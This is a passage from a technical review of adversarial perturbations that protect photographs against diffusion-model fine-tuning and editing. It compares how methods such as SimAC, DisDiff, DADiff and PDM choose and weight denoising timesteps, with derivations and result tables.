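As t approaches 0, the factor √(1 − ᾱ_t) goes to zero, and so does the prediction. As t approaches T, the prediction approaches z_t. The derivation is exact for the latent of a single image, because Stable Diffusion's encoder samples that latent from a Gaussian, but it is an approximation across many images. In a brief check on 1,000 images, the distributions of latent values were roughly bell-shaped but clearly not Gaussian.

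The formula also gives the response to a perturbation. Take a direction in which natural latents vary with variance λ. A shift of Δ along it changes the best prediction by

c_t / (1 + λ c_t²) · Δ

Setting λ = 0 gives the earlier estimate, in which any change in a direction where natural latents never vary must be noise. For λ > 0, the response peaks at c_t = 1/√λ and falls to zero as t approaches 0. The table lists responses under Stable Diffusion's schedule for two directions, in which latents have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Each response is the change in predicted noise per unit of latent change.

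| t | ᾱ_t | c_t | Response, standard deviation 1 | Response, standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 34 | 0.03 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 11 | 0.09 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 2.9 | 0.31 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0.49 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 800 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

At t = 800 the simple estimate is accurate both in directions where latents vary little and in directions where they vary a lot. At t = 100 it is still good in the low-variance directions but about ten times too high in the high-variance ones. A perturbation in a high-variance direction looks like an ordinary difference between two pictures, and at t = 100 enough of the image remains for the denoiser to treat it as one. The lowest t at which the estimate holds therefore depends on the perturbation. The response peaks near t = 355 when the latents have a standard deviation of 1 along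 the perturbation's direction, and near t = 10 when the standard deviation is 0.1.

The same assumption gives the lowest loss that any denoiser could reach, which is λc_t² / (1 + λc_t²) per latent value in a given direction. It approaches 1 at t = 0 and 0 at large t. (Styborski and colleagues print a slightly different variance for the prediction error, with an extra identity matrix. That version would leave a large error at t = T, against their own measurements, so the variance of the noise given z_t is the better one to use.)

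The typical size of the gradient with respect to the latent is the response multiplied by the typical error. Between t = 100 and t = 800, this size falls by a factor of about 8 in directions where natural latents have a standard deviation of 1, and by a factor of almost 200 where the standard deviation is 0.1. An ideal denoiser's gradients at large t are therefore small in every direction, and by far the smallest in the directions where natural latents vary least.

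### The loss on clean and perturbed images

Styborski and colleagues measured the loss of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 clean images from the LAION Aesthetic collection and on 1,000 images perturbed by AdvDM, at 21 equally spaced timesteps. They computed the perturbations in 100 steps of 1/256 with a budget of 16/256.

On clean images, the median loss fell steadily from its maximum at t = 0 to about zero at t = T. The norm of the predicted noise rose from near 0 to 128, which is the expected norm of pure noise in Stable Diffusion's latent space of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 values (√16,384 = 128). Both curves agree with the Gaussian derivation.

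The perturbation raised the loss at lower-middle timesteps and left it unchanged at t = 0 and at high t. The loss is highest at t = 0, but there it measures only the size of the noise, which changes to the picture can't affect, so a high loss doesn't mean that a timestep is vulnerable. At high t the perturbation does reach the denoiser, but c_t is too small for it to change the loss much. Even a shift as large as the latents themselves (Δ = 1 in every value) would add only about 0.04 per value at t = 800 through the squared term.

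The grid of 21 timesteps has one measurement every 50 steps, which is coarse but probably adequate for most of the range. *Make the Most of Everything* (2025), which describes an attack on fine-tuning, notes that gradients at neighbouring timesteps are correlated, and *Disrupting Diffusion-based Inpainters with Semantic Digression* found that an inpainting model's internal activations were similar across the first sampling steps. Near t = 0, however, c_t falls from 34 to about 4 within the first 50 timesteps, and the grid is too coarse to capture that drop.

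The experiment tests only AdvDM, which draws its timesteps uniformly, so the flat loss at high t could in principle reflect how AdvDM distributes its iterations rather than a limit on all perturbations. Styborski and colleagues argue that perturbations of this kind gain most of their content at lower-middle timesteps because the gradients at high t are near zero. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so an iteration at t = 900 still changes the image by a full step. That step lacks a useful direction because the gradient there follows a small error that depends heavily on the noise drawn, and it can even undo progress made by a better iteration.

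*Make the Most of Everything* reports a similar result. During the attack, the loss fluctuated widely and irregularly when each iteration used one random timestep, but rose steadily when each iteration combined the gradients of several. This suggests that a single random timestep often gives a poor direction for updating the perturbation, though it provides little evidence about which timesteps contributed most.

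The shape of the loss curve also depends on what the network predicts. Some diffusion models predict the clean latent instead of the noise, and Styborski and colleagues point out that the pattern then reverses, because such a network can return its input at t = 0 but can do no better than predict an average image at t = T. An error in the predicted noise equals c_t times the error in the implied clean latent, so an error of 1 in the clean latent corresponds to a noise error of 2.9 at t = 100 but only 0.2 at t = 800. Even when the noise-prediction loss hardly moves at large t, the implied clean latent may therefore have changed a good deal.

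### A similar effect in noisy classifiers

In *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025), Lei, Guo and colleagues report the same insensitivity in a different loss. They attack a classifier trained on noisy images, a type that can steer a diffusion model towards a chosen class. Each iteration of their method, ScorePGD, adds noise to the image at a fixed timestep and changes the pixels to lower the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label.

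The attack was run with t = 20, 40 and 60, and the perturbed images were tested on ordinary classifiers that the attack had not used. The smallest t mostly worked best. The images fooled a ResNet50 in 66.4%, 64.6% and 62.0% of cases, respectively, and the largest network tested in 62.1%, 60.1% and 55.3%. When the target classifier first purified its input with a diffusion model, the trend was weaker, with success rates of 66.4%, 66.7% and 63.9% on ResNet50.

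Lei and colleagues report that the loss didn't change at all during PGD at large t. They give no curve and don't define "large", so the observation is hard to compare with the results for Stable Diffusion. It also concerns a classifier's log-likelihood, which involves no prediction of noise. This suggests that part of the insensitivity comes from the noisy input itself and would appear with almost any loss.

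Their explanation is that the Gaussian noise becomes much larger than the perturbation and masks it. This is incomplete, because a perturbation pushes thousands of pixels in one coordinated direction, while random noise of the same size per pixel has only a small component in that direction. A perturbation can therefore remain effective even when the noise in each pixel is larger than the change to it. The perturbation does stop working at some noise level, but comparing its size per pixel with that of the noise won't give that level.

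### Image gradients and spatial frequency

In *SimAC*, Wang, Tan and colleagues ran the Anti-DreamBooth attack and recorded the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value at each timestep. The largest, mean and median absolute gradients all fell as t grew, and the number of absolute gradients below 10⁻¹⁰ rose sharply in the later part of the range. They concluded that an attack drawing t uniformly wastes many of its iterations, and they used this result to design a search for better timesteps.

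However, their count doesn't distinguish gradients of exactly zero, which leave a pixel unchanged, from tiny ones, which PGD still turns into full steps.

To explain the pattern, Wang and colleagues reconstructed the picture from its noisy latent at several timesteps and compared each reconstruction with the original, frequency by frequency. For t between 0 and 100, the reconstruction differed from the original mainly in the high frequencies, which carry edges and texture. For t between 700 and 800, it differed mainly in the low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading. The features of one layer in the denoiser's decoder also responded less to fine detail as t increased.

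One argument is that adversarial perturbations consist mostly of high frequencies, so they can interfere with the denoiser at small t, when it is recovering fine detail. At large t the denoiser is still recovering coarse structure, which these perturbations hardly affect.

The argument is missing a step, because the frequency comparison shows where the reconstruction is wrong, whereas a gradient depends on how the prediction reacts to a change. A large low-frequency error at t = 750 doesn't by itself make the gradient small. The Gaussian calculation can supply the missing step if latents, like photographs, vary much less at high frequencies than at low ones. Fine detail then belongs to the directions with a small standard deviation, where the gradient falls almost 200-fold between t = 100 and t = 800, and coarse structure to those where it falls only about eightfold. This supports the explanation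 of Wang and colleagues, but it also implies that a perturbation made of coarse changes would lose much less of its gradient at large t.

Some perturbations may be closer to that kind. Styborski and colleagues compared the frequency spectra of clean and perturbed latents. AdvDM produced latents with more high-frequency power than clean ones, while the encoder attack and the loss-lowering version of AdvDM produced latents with less. All these attacks favour high frequencies in the pixels, so the encoder evidently changes the frequency content. The explanation in *SimAC* therefore fits AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth, which both maximise the denoising loss, better than it fits an attack on the encoder.

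Liu, An and colleagues (2024), in *Disrupting Diffusion*, took a second measurement of the image gradient. For each timestep they computed a score from two quantities. One is the sum N_t of the absolute gradients over all pixel values. The other is the entropy H_t, which is high when the gradient is spread evenly over the image and low when it is concentrated in a few places. To get the entropy, they turn the gradients into positive weights p_t that add up to one, using the softmax function:

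H_t = − Σ_i p_t(i) · log p_t(i)

score(t) = norm(N_t) − norm(H_t)

Here "norm" rescales each quantity to the range 0 to 1 across all timesteps. A high score means the gradient is strong and concentrated in one region, such as the face. The score dropped considerably as t increased.

This agrees with *SimAC* on the direction of the trend but gives little information about its size, since the rescaling removes the original units. The two parts of the score also overlap. The softmax of numbers that are all close to zero is nearly uniform, whatever their pattern, so weak gradients automatically produce high entropy. The drop in the score may therefore mostly reflect the drop in gradient size, which affects both parts.

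Liu and colleagues give separate evidence that the face matters more at small t. They mapped the cross-attention between the image and the rare word that stands for the person in a DreamBooth prompt. At large t, the word's attention fell on areas that had little to do with identity, and it moved to the face as t decreased. This evidence gives an owner who wants to hide a likeness reason to prefer smaller timesteps, though attention maps show where a word has influence, not how easily a perturbation can disrupt that influence.

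### Why the text embedding has a different profile

In textual inversion, a perturbation acts only through the gradient with respect to the new word's embedding v:

∇_v L_t = 2 · (∂ε_θ/∂v)ᵀ · r

There is no factor √ᾱ_t, because the text enters the denoiser without noise at every timestep.

Styborski and colleagues measured this gradient after 1,000 steps of textual inversion, computing 1,000 losses for each of their ten objects at 21 timesteps. It was close to zero at high t, largest at lower-middle t, and small again near t = 0. The gradient declines at high t because the prediction error vanishes, as with image gradients. Near t = 0 the error is largest, so the small gradient must come from the other factor, the denoiser's response to the text.

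A prompt helps the denoiser by narrowing down what the image might show. At t = 100, the noisy latent already shows nearly everything, so changing a word in the prompt would hardly change the prediction. But the denoiser must still distinguish the image's fine texture from noise, and this depends on exactly the details that a perturbation alters. The denoiser can therefore respond most strongly to changes in the image at timesteps where it barely responds to changes in the prompt.

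The researchers made semantic sensitivity maps by replacing one word's embedding with that of a random word and recording how much the predicted noise changed at each point of the latent. Before any training, the new word affected the region of the unfamiliar object at timesteps between about 300 and 700. After 500 training steps on clean pictures, the object stood out more clearly. After training on perturbed pictures, the maps became very noisy, particularly at lower-middle timesteps, and the word's influence spread far beyond the object.

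This profile doesn't depend on how the attack chose its timesteps. The encoder attack never runs the denoiser, but textual inversion on its images showed the same bias towards lower timesteps, as did training on clean images. Styborski and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because a perturbed latent makes up more of the noisy mixture at small t. Among the attacks they examined this way, only the loss-lowering version of AdvDM weakened the bias.

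In an appendix, they also write that at t = 0 there is no gradient with respect to any of the denoiser's inputs, which would include the image. This seems to contradict *SimAC*, where the image gradients grow as t gets smaller, but the claim is about a limit, while the measurements in *SimAC* cover the timesteps a model actually uses. In Stable Diffusion, even the first timestep adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03. For a direction in which latents have a standard deviation of 0.1, the response in the table is 2.7 at that timestep, the same as at t = 100. So although the image gradient vanishes at t = 0 in theory, the response to fine-grained perturbations may not decline much at any timestep the model is trained on. Styborski and colleagues measured only the text gradient, which starts to decline much earlier as t falls.

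Even the text gradient does not reliably predict what the embedding learns. Training on clean images using only timesteps below 100 gave a similarity to the real object of 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the full range, which is consistent with the weak gradients at those timesteps. But training only on timesteps of 900 and above, where the gradients are also close to zero, still reached 0.31. One likely reason is that textual inversion normally uses an optimiser from the Adam family, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients. The embedding therefore still moves when every gradient is small, and it learns as long as the gradients point in a consistent direction.

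## Choosing timesteps to disrupt fine-tuning

AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth draw t uniformly for every PGD iteration. About half of their updates therefore use timesteps above 500, where gradients are weak and depend heavily on the noise drawn. Since 2024, researchers have either concentrated the updates on timesteps with strong gradients or combined the gradients of several timesteps before each update. Combining gradients takes more compute, because every update needs several passes through the denoiser, but it covers the range of timesteps on which the adversary will fine-tune. Concentrated updates ignore most of that range.

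### SimAC's search for strong gradients

Wang and colleagues don't decide in advance which timesteps are useful. SimAC, their extension of Anti-DreamBooth, searches for them on the image itself, starting from the full range of 1,000:

1. Draw five timesteps at random from those that remain.
2. At each of the five, compute the gradient of the denoising loss with respect to the image and add up its absolute values over all pixels.
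3. Delete every timestep within 20 of the one with the smallest sum.
4. Take one PGD step on the image, using the gradient with the largest sum.
5. Stop when at most 100 timesteps remain, or after 50 rounds. Otherwise return to step 1.

The search returns only the surviving timesteps, and the attack itself then draws t from them.

Each deletion removes about 40 consecutive timesteps, so going from 1,000 timesteps to 100 takes at least 23 rounds and 115 gradients. Most searches take longer because a deletion at the edge of the range or beside an earlier gap removes fewer than 40. The cap of 50 rounds limits a search to 250 gradients.

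The search strongly favours small t, although no rule in the algorithm refers to it. If the gradient always shrank as t grew, each round would delete the timesteps around the largest of five chosen at random, and by a rough calculation most of the remaining timesteps would be below t = 150. In practice, each sum also depends on the noise drawn, so some larger timesteps may remain by chance.

Wang and colleagues prove that trimming the range in this way raises the average size of the gradient. That is a weak argument for better protection, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. The consistency of the gradient's direction across different draws of noise matters more, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

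SimAC also changes the loss to maximise both the denoising error and the squared distance between the denoiser's internal features for the original and the perturbed image, with equal weight on each. The features come from layers 9 to 11 of the U-Net's decoder, which Wang and colleagues chose because these layers respond most to fine texture.

They tested Anti-DreamBooth with SimAC on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a budget of 16/255, using portraits of about 50 people from each of two datasets, CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2. They fine-tuned DreamBooth models on the perturbed portraits for 1,000 steps and generated 30 pictures per prompt. They then ran a face detector on the pictures and used a face-recognition network to compare each detected face with the real person. The table shows how adding SimAC to Anti-DreamBooth changed the results. The rare string "sks" stands for the person.

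| Prompt | CelebA-HQ, no face found | CelebA-HQ, identity similarity | VGGFace2, no face found | VGGFace2, identity similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of sks person" | 77% → 87% | 0.28 → 0.31 | 65% → 80% | 0.30 → 0.31 |
| "a dslr portrait of sks person" | 87% → 97% | 0.19 → 0.12 | 77% → 96% | 0.23 → 0.11 |
| "a photo of sks person looking at the mirror" | 43% → 92% | 0.22 → 0.12 | 45% → 90% | 0.25 → 0.13 |
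| "a photo of sks person in front of eiffel tower" | 56% → 66% | 0.06 → 0.05 | 55% → 61% | 0.10 → 0.09 |

The largest gain was for the mirror prompt, where the failure rate on CelebA-HQ rose from 42.86% to 91.90%. For the training prompt, in the first row, identity similarity got slightly worse. PhotoGuard's encoder attack reached 0.25 for this prompt, although Wang and colleagues write that their identity scores are the lowest of all methods.

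The slight worsening may not mean much, because the recognition network can score only pictures in which the detector found a face. On CelebA-HQ, these were 13% of the pictures for SimAC and 23% for Anti-DreamBooth. The few faces still detected after a stronger attack are probably the least damaged. Multiplying the similarity by the share of pictures with a face gives 0.064 for Anti-DreamBooth and 0.040 for SimAC, so by this measure SimAC does better on this prompt too.

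The results support SimAC as a package, but they don't show that restricting t was what helped, because Wang and colleagues never tested the timestep search and the feature loss separately. The number of updates may also have differed. They ran SimAC with nine PGD steps per round, whereas other groups run Anti-DreamBooth with six. If their baseline also used six, SimAC had 50% more updates.

### DisDiff's smaller steps at large t

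Liu and colleagues keep the uniform draw of t and change the length of the PGD step. Their method, DisDiff, multiplies the step by

h(t) = ½ · ( cos(πt/T) + 1 )

With a step of 0.005, a pixel moves by 0.0049 at t = 100, by 0.0025 at t = 500 and by 0.0005 at t = 800. Large timesteps therefore lose most of the influence they have under PGD's sign update.

Liu and colleagues compute a score for each timestep, gradient size minus entropy, but this formula doesn't use it. They took the scores as evidence that useful timesteps become rarer as t grows, and then picked a falling curve by hand. The curve is the same for every photograph and every model, so DisDiff needs no search, but it can't adapt to a particular photograph or model.

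They also tried two other decreasing curves. The table gives the factor by which each curve multiplies the step, computed from their formulas and Stable Diffusion's noise schedule.

| Curve | t = 100 | t = 500 | t = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| ᾱ_t | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Logarithm | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The cosine gave the lowest identity similarity. It is also the mildest of the three, since it keeps half of the step at t = 500, where SimAC's search would probably have removed it entirely. This suggests that middle timesteps are worth keeping. But the logarithm also scales the steps by only about 0.15 on average, against 0.5 for the cosine, so it may have done worse only because the perturbation moved less in total.

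DisDiff's second component is meant to stop the model from connecting the word "sks" with the face. It changes the pixels to reduce that word's share of the denoiser's cross-attention (squared and summed over the image). Unlike Wang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues tested their components separately. Compared with Anti-DreamBooth, the step scaling alone made the detector miss more faces and lowered identity similarity, and so did the attention loss alone. The step scaling result is the most direct evidence that giving less weight to large t helps against DreamBooth.

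The full method produced larger gains on VGGFace2 than on CelebA-HQ. On VGGFace2, with a budget of 0.05, the share of pictures without a detectable face rose from 62% to 77% for the training prompt and from 72% to 95% for the "dslr portrait" prompt. On CelebA-HQ, despite a larger budget of 0.07, it rose only from 56% to 62% for the first prompt and from 48% to 55% for the second.

### Cancellation and unstable gradients

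In *Preventing Latent Diffusion Model-Based Image Mimicry via Angle Shifting and Ensemble Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) dispute both methods' assumption that large timesteps are of little use. They compared the gradients for one image at ten timesteps and found that those at small t looked mostly like noise, while those at large t contained more of the image's structure. They call the two kinds of gradient complementary and attribute the weakness of denoiser attacks to two other causes.

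The first is cancellation. Each sampling step subtracts part of the predicted noise from the noisy latent. If a perturbation has shifted the latent by Δ and the prediction has a component in the direction of Δ, the subtraction removes some of the perturbation. Li and colleagues split the prediction into a part parallel to Δ and a part perpendicular to it. They call what is left of Δ after subtracting the parallel part the effective vector. When they ran the usual attack, which maximises the squared error, with t fixed at 100, the perturbation grew, but the parallel part grew too and the effective vector became shorter.

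This fits the estimate that a denoiser which treats Δ as noise shifts its prediction by c_t · Δ. But the lengths aren't literal, because Li and colleagues leave out the coefficients of the sampling formula. With Stable Diffusion's schedule, one step of a full 1,000-step sampler at t = 100 removes only about 1.3% of a perturbation that the denoiser treats entirely as noise, so the cancellation has to build up over many steps.

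They trace the problem to the squared error, which an attack can raise just by making the predicted noise longer. A longer prediction usually has a longer component along Δ too. Their replacement depends only on the angle between the predicted noise and the true noise:

maximise E [ 1 − cos( ε_θ(z_t, t), ε ) ]

In the same test at t = 100, the predicted noise no longer grew, and the effective vector became longer. The new loss no longer rewards the prediction's length, but cancellation is still possible because a prediction can turn towards Δ without getting longer.

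Instability is the other cause they name. At t = 700, ten draws of noise gave ten visibly different gradients for the same image, and updates that follow such gradients partly undo each other. Li and colleagues respond in two ways. They draw the noise ε once per image and keep it for the whole attack, and they average gradients over groups of timesteps:

1. Draw 100 timesteps and sort them.
2. Form 20 groups of five, each spread over the whole range. The first group takes the 1st, 21st, 41st, 61st and 81st timestep in the sorted list, which are on average about 10, 208, 406, 604 and 802.
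3. For each group, compute the five gradients with respect to the latent, divide each by its own standard deviation, and average them.
4. Pass the average back through the encoder to the pixels and take one PGD step.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives t = 802 as much weight as t = 10. The attack uses 100 denoiser gradients, the same number as an ordinary attack with 100 iterations, but makes only 20 updates and runs the encoder's backward pass only 20 times.

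Li and colleagues tested this on 500 CelebA-HQ faces with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They edited the faces with SDEdit at three strengths, up to 0.3, which starts denoising near t = 300. The table shows the FID of the edited pictures, where a higher number means more damage.

| Attack | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 19.1 | 23.0 |
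| AdvDM | 62.7 | 67.7 | 84.7 |
| AdvDM, fixed noise | 63.5 | 74.0 | 94.4 |
| AdvDM, cosine loss | 62.9 | 70.0 | 87.0 |
| AdvDM, fixed noise and cosine loss | 62.7 | 73.8 | 91.8 |
| AdvDM, fixed noise, cosine loss and averaging | 66.6 | 79.0 | 99.5 |

At strength 0.3, fixing the noise alone gives about two thirds of the total gain. The perturbation evidently carries over to the editing process even though it was made with a single draw of noise. The cosine loss adds little by itself, and adding it to fixed noise slightly lowers the FID. Cancellation may accurately describe what happens inside the denoiser, but correcting for it hardly changes the result. Averaging adds another 4 to 8 points.

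Those few points are valuable evidence because averaging used no more gradients here than the attack it improved on. But this test was on editing, which doesn't train the model, and as in Xue and Chen's test of AdvDM, about 70% of the gradients came from timesteps that the edits never ran. Li and colleagues didn't try drawing t only from the range in use, which would have taken less compute.

### Summing over the whole range

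*DADiff*, the attack on DreamBooth described in *Make the Most of Everything*, takes averaging much further. It divides the 1,000 timesteps into 25 segments of 40, draws one timestep at random from each segment, and sums the 25 gradients before each PGD step. The rest follows Anti-DreamBooth.

DADiff also disturbs the denoiser's attention layers. It pushes the self-attention outputs for the perturbed image away from those for the original. For cross-attention, it first computes a corrupted prompt vector by maximising the denoising loss over that vector. It then makes the perturbed image under the normal prompt behave like the clean image under the corrupted one.

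DADiff's sum over segments differs from the average of Li and colleagues in that it rescales the total but not the individual gradients. Strong gradients therefore dominate the sum, and the segments at large t contribute little. In effect, this is a soft form of selection made after computing all the gradients.

In the ablation, the detector found no face in 32% of the generated pictures when each update used one random timestep, and in 93% when each update averaged over 25. These are means across 32 people and five prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both versions took 300 PGD steps, so the averaged attack used 7,500 timestep draws and the other only 300. The comparison shows that 25 times the computation helps a lot, but not whether averaging is the best use of it. An owner could instead take more single-timestep steps, or draw several noise samples at a few good timesteps.

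Comparing Anti-DreamBooth with DADiff without its attention losses isolates the effect of averaging better. This version of DADiff is essentially Anti-DreamBooth with summed gradients (the ablation apparently leaves the summing on), and it reached 59%, while Anti-DreamBooth reached 37% under the same conditions. Adding the attention losses raises 59% to 93%. With single timesteps, the same losses bring no benefit, and the score is 32%, slightly below plain Anti-DreamBooth. This is plausibly because a more complicated loss has noisier gradients and needs averaging before it helps.

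### Selection against averaging

*Make the Most of Everything* also retests SimAC and DisDiff. The results below are again the shares of pictures without a detectable face, averaged over the same people and prompts. In each column, the owner and the adversary use the same version of Stable Diffusion.

| Method | Treatment of t | SD 1.4 | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | uniform | 48% | 37% | 16% |
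| SimAC | search | 29% | 26% | 70% |
| DisDiff | smaller steps at large t | 19% | 62% | 70% |
| DADiff | sum over 25 segments | 94% | 93% | 72% |

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model for which Wang and colleagues developed SimAC, SimAC's search does almost as well as summing 25 gradients, with a small fraction of the computation. On versions 1.4 and 1.5, it does worse than choosing timesteps uniformly at random. DisDiff is also inconsistent across the three versions, but in a different pattern. Of these methods, only DADiff works well on all three.

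The group behind the best method in the table ran all the tests, so the other methods may not have been tuned as carefully. Even so, if small timesteps were always the right ones to attack, the benefit should appear on all three versions, and it doesn't. SimAC's choice of decoder layers or its narrow range of timesteps may suit version 2.1 better than the others, but the two parts would have to be tested separately to find out which.

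An independent comparison adds the perturbation budget to the picture. Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, tested eight methods in a common framework, with a PGD step of 1/255 for all of them. They protected four photographs per person for 50 people from VGGFace2, and four works per artist for 50 artists, and fine-tuned DreamBooth on the results. No method won on every measure. The FID of the pictures generated after training on the perturbed faces was as follows, again with higher numbers meaning more damage:

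| Budget | Anti-DreamBooth | SimAC | MetaCloak | PhotoGuard (encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 289 | 324 | 275 | 266 |
| 8/255 | 339 | 356 | 373 | 355 |
| 12/255 | 381 | 377 | 429 | 407 |
| 16/255 | 417 | 393 | 449 | 422 |

As the budget grows, SimAC's lead over Anti-DreamBooth shrinks from 35 points to 17, then becomes a deficit of 4 and finally 24. One explanation is that each update takes up a smaller share of a larger budget. One misguided update of 1/255 changes a pixel by a quarter of the permitted amount when the budget is 4/255, but by only a sixteenth when it is 16/255. Avoiding bad timesteps should therefore matter most when the budget is small. With a large budget, the many updates from uniformly drawn timesteps can average out, and the wider range of timesteps may become an advantage.

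At 16/255, SimAC's perturbation was the least visible of the eight, with a score of 0.39 on LPIPS, a network-based measure of visible difference, against 0.46 for Anti-DreamBooth. Part of its deficit may therefore come from using less of the budget. It still had the lowest score on CLIP-IQA, a measure of image quality, at every budget. Ye and colleagues give two different FIDs for training on unprotected faces, 200 and 283, so their results rank the methods but don't show how much protection a budget of 4/255 gives. They also didn't measure face detection or identity, which Wang and colleagues reported, and didn't test DisDiff or any form of gradient averaging.

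MetaCloak, which did best at budgets of 12/255 and above, trains its perturbations against several surrogate models and under random image transformations. These distinguishing ideas concern the model and the image rather than the timestep, and at those budgets they seem to have helped more than SimAC's.

An experiment to decide between selection and averaging would fix the loss, the model and the number of denoiser gradients, and vary only how the attack chooses and combines timesteps. Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but for editing. For fine-tuning, the evidence favours averaging when the owner has enough compute, and some weighting towards small t when the owner doesn't, at least on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and with a small budget.

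### A return to random timesteps

Later methods mostly change parts of the attack other than the choice of timestep. *DLADiff* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025) draws t uniformly from 1 to 999 at every stage and uses two surrogate models. It fully fine-tunes one on clean photographs of the person and then freezes it. The other starts from the released model and changes during the attack. Each round first pushes the second model's attention maps for the perturbed photograph away from the frozen model's maps for the clean one, then maximises the denoising loss, and finally trains the second model on the perturbed photographs.

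The idea is that attention maps only show what a fine-tuned model will look for once the model has learned the face. A surrogate that still has its released weights can't provide such maps. (DLADiff adds another perturbation against generators that copy a face from a single photograph with a fixed face encoder, which involves no timestep.)

On CelebA-HQ with the training prompt, the detector found a face in 85% of the pictures under Anti-DreamBooth, 48% under DisDiff and 20% under DLADiff. On VGGFace2, DLADiff beat Anti-DreamBooth by less, with 61% against 68%, and did worse with the "dslr portrait" prompt, with 81% against 75%. DisDiff, the only method in this comparison that gives less weight to large t, did worse than Anti-DreamBooth on VGGFace2 with both prompts.

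Jia and colleagues varied the surrogates and the alternating scheme in their ablation, but not the timesteps. Their results show that better surrogates can outweigh DisDiff's step scaling on CelebA-HQ, but not whether DLADiff would gain from a better choice of t.

DLADiff may not weight all timesteps equally, because its printed algorithm multiplies the step size by the gradient itself instead of the gradient's sign. If the code does this too, the weak gradients at large t hardly change the image, and DLADiff weights timesteps much as DisDiff does, but without a scheduler. Jia and colleagues call the procedure PGD, which usually uses the sign, so they may have left it out of the printed algorithm by mistake.

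*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) replaces the optimisation for each image with a trained generator. The generator, called the protective diffusion model (PDM), is a small diffusion model that starts from noise and refines a perturbation over 50 steps, which takes about a second per photograph. Earlier generators of this kind produced a perturbation in one step. The method therefore involves two kinds of timestep, PDM's own and those of the Stable Diffusion model used to evaluate the perturbation during training.

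For the judging model, Park and colleagues draw the timestep at random. What they change is the direction of the attack. With r again standing for the prediction error, they choose some target image, compute its error r_target, and train towards perturbations that

maximise ⟨ r, r_target ⟩ / ‖ r_target ‖

This measures how far the error on the protected photograph extends in the target's direction. AdvDM raises the error in whatever direction is easiest, which can differ between photographs. A model fine-tuned on photographs whose errors all share one direction should learn a consistent bias, which then appears in everything it generates.

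Park and colleagues average r_target once over many timesteps and noise draws, then reuse the result for every photograph. This adds negligible computation per image, and every update aims in the same direction regardless of which t and ε are sampled. Li and colleagues also reduce the randomness in the updates, but they do it by fixing the noise.

The average also weights timesteps unequally. If latents followed a Gaussian distribution, the average error at timestep t would equal the target's distance from the mean latent multiplied by the denoiser's response to a change in the latent. That response is weak at large t, so small and middle timesteps largely determine the target direction, even without being deliberately selected.

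Park and colleagues explicitly exclude some timesteps, but only in the generator. When they train the generator directly on the loss above, they skip the first 30% of its sampling steps, where the perturbation is still mostly noise.

The researchers compared PDM with nine other methods on 20 people from CelebA-HQ, using a perturbation budget of 12/255. The adversary fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA. Their main score multiplies identity similarity by the share of pictures with a detectable face, so a lower score means better protection. The score was 0.443 without protection and 0.061 with PDM. A weakened version of PDM, with perturbations about as visible as those of the other methods, scored 0.084.

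Among the older methods, Anti-DreamBooth scored 0.311, MetaCloak 0.331 and AdvDM 0.345, while PhotoGuard's encoder attack scored 0.151. MetaCloak did well in Ye and colleagues' tests but poorly here, which shows how much such rankings depend on the fine-tuning method and the measure. SimAC and DisDiff weren't among the nine methods tested, so the results aren't direct evidence about timestep selection. But for a better choice of t to be worth the extra computation on this model, it would have to cut Anti-DreamBooth's score by more than half just to match PhotoGuard's attack, which never runs the denoiser.

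## How an error at one denoising step reaches the final image

In sampling, each denoising step works on the output of the previous one, so an error at t = 800 passes through hundreds of further steps, which can enlarge it, remove it or leave it roughly unchanged. The damage from an attack on sampling therefore depends on how easily the owner can disturb a step and on how the remaining steps change the disturbance. In fine-tuning, a wrong prediction at one timestep never becomes the input to another, because every iteration uses a freshly noised image.

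### Growth and correction

Run the sampler twice with the same random noise, once normally and once with an error somewhere along the way. Let Δ_t be the difference between the two latents at timestep t, and Δε_t the difference between the two noise predictions. Subtracting one run's update from the other's gives

Δ_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( Δ_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · Δε_t )

If a shift enters at timestep n and doesn't change the denoiser's predictions, Δε_t is zero and each step multiplies the shift by 1/√α_t, which is slightly more than one. By the final latent, the shift has grown by a factor of 1/√ᾱ_n. With Stable Diffusion's schedule, this factor is about 1.1 for a shift at t = 100, 1.9 at t = 500 and 5 at t = 800.

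At the other extreme, the denoiser predicts the whole shift as noise. Its prediction then changes by Δ_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t), and the step at t = 500 shrinks the shift by about 0.4%. If the prediction had not changed, the step would have enlarged the shift by 0.2%. The shrinkage gets stronger towards t = 0, and none of the shift remains in the final image. Real denoisers fall between these extremes, and where they fall largely determines whether errors at large t matter.

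### The mean fluctuation attack

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) based the attack in *Step Vulnerability Guided Mean Fluctuation Adversarial Attack against Conditional Diffusion Models* on errors that grow during denoising. They had noticed that shifting the mean of the initial noise by 10% makes a diffusion model generate a blank image without texture. If that means adding 0.1 to every value, and later steps don't correct it, the shift grows to about 1.5 in the final latent under Stable Diffusion's schedule, so the blank image isn't surprising.

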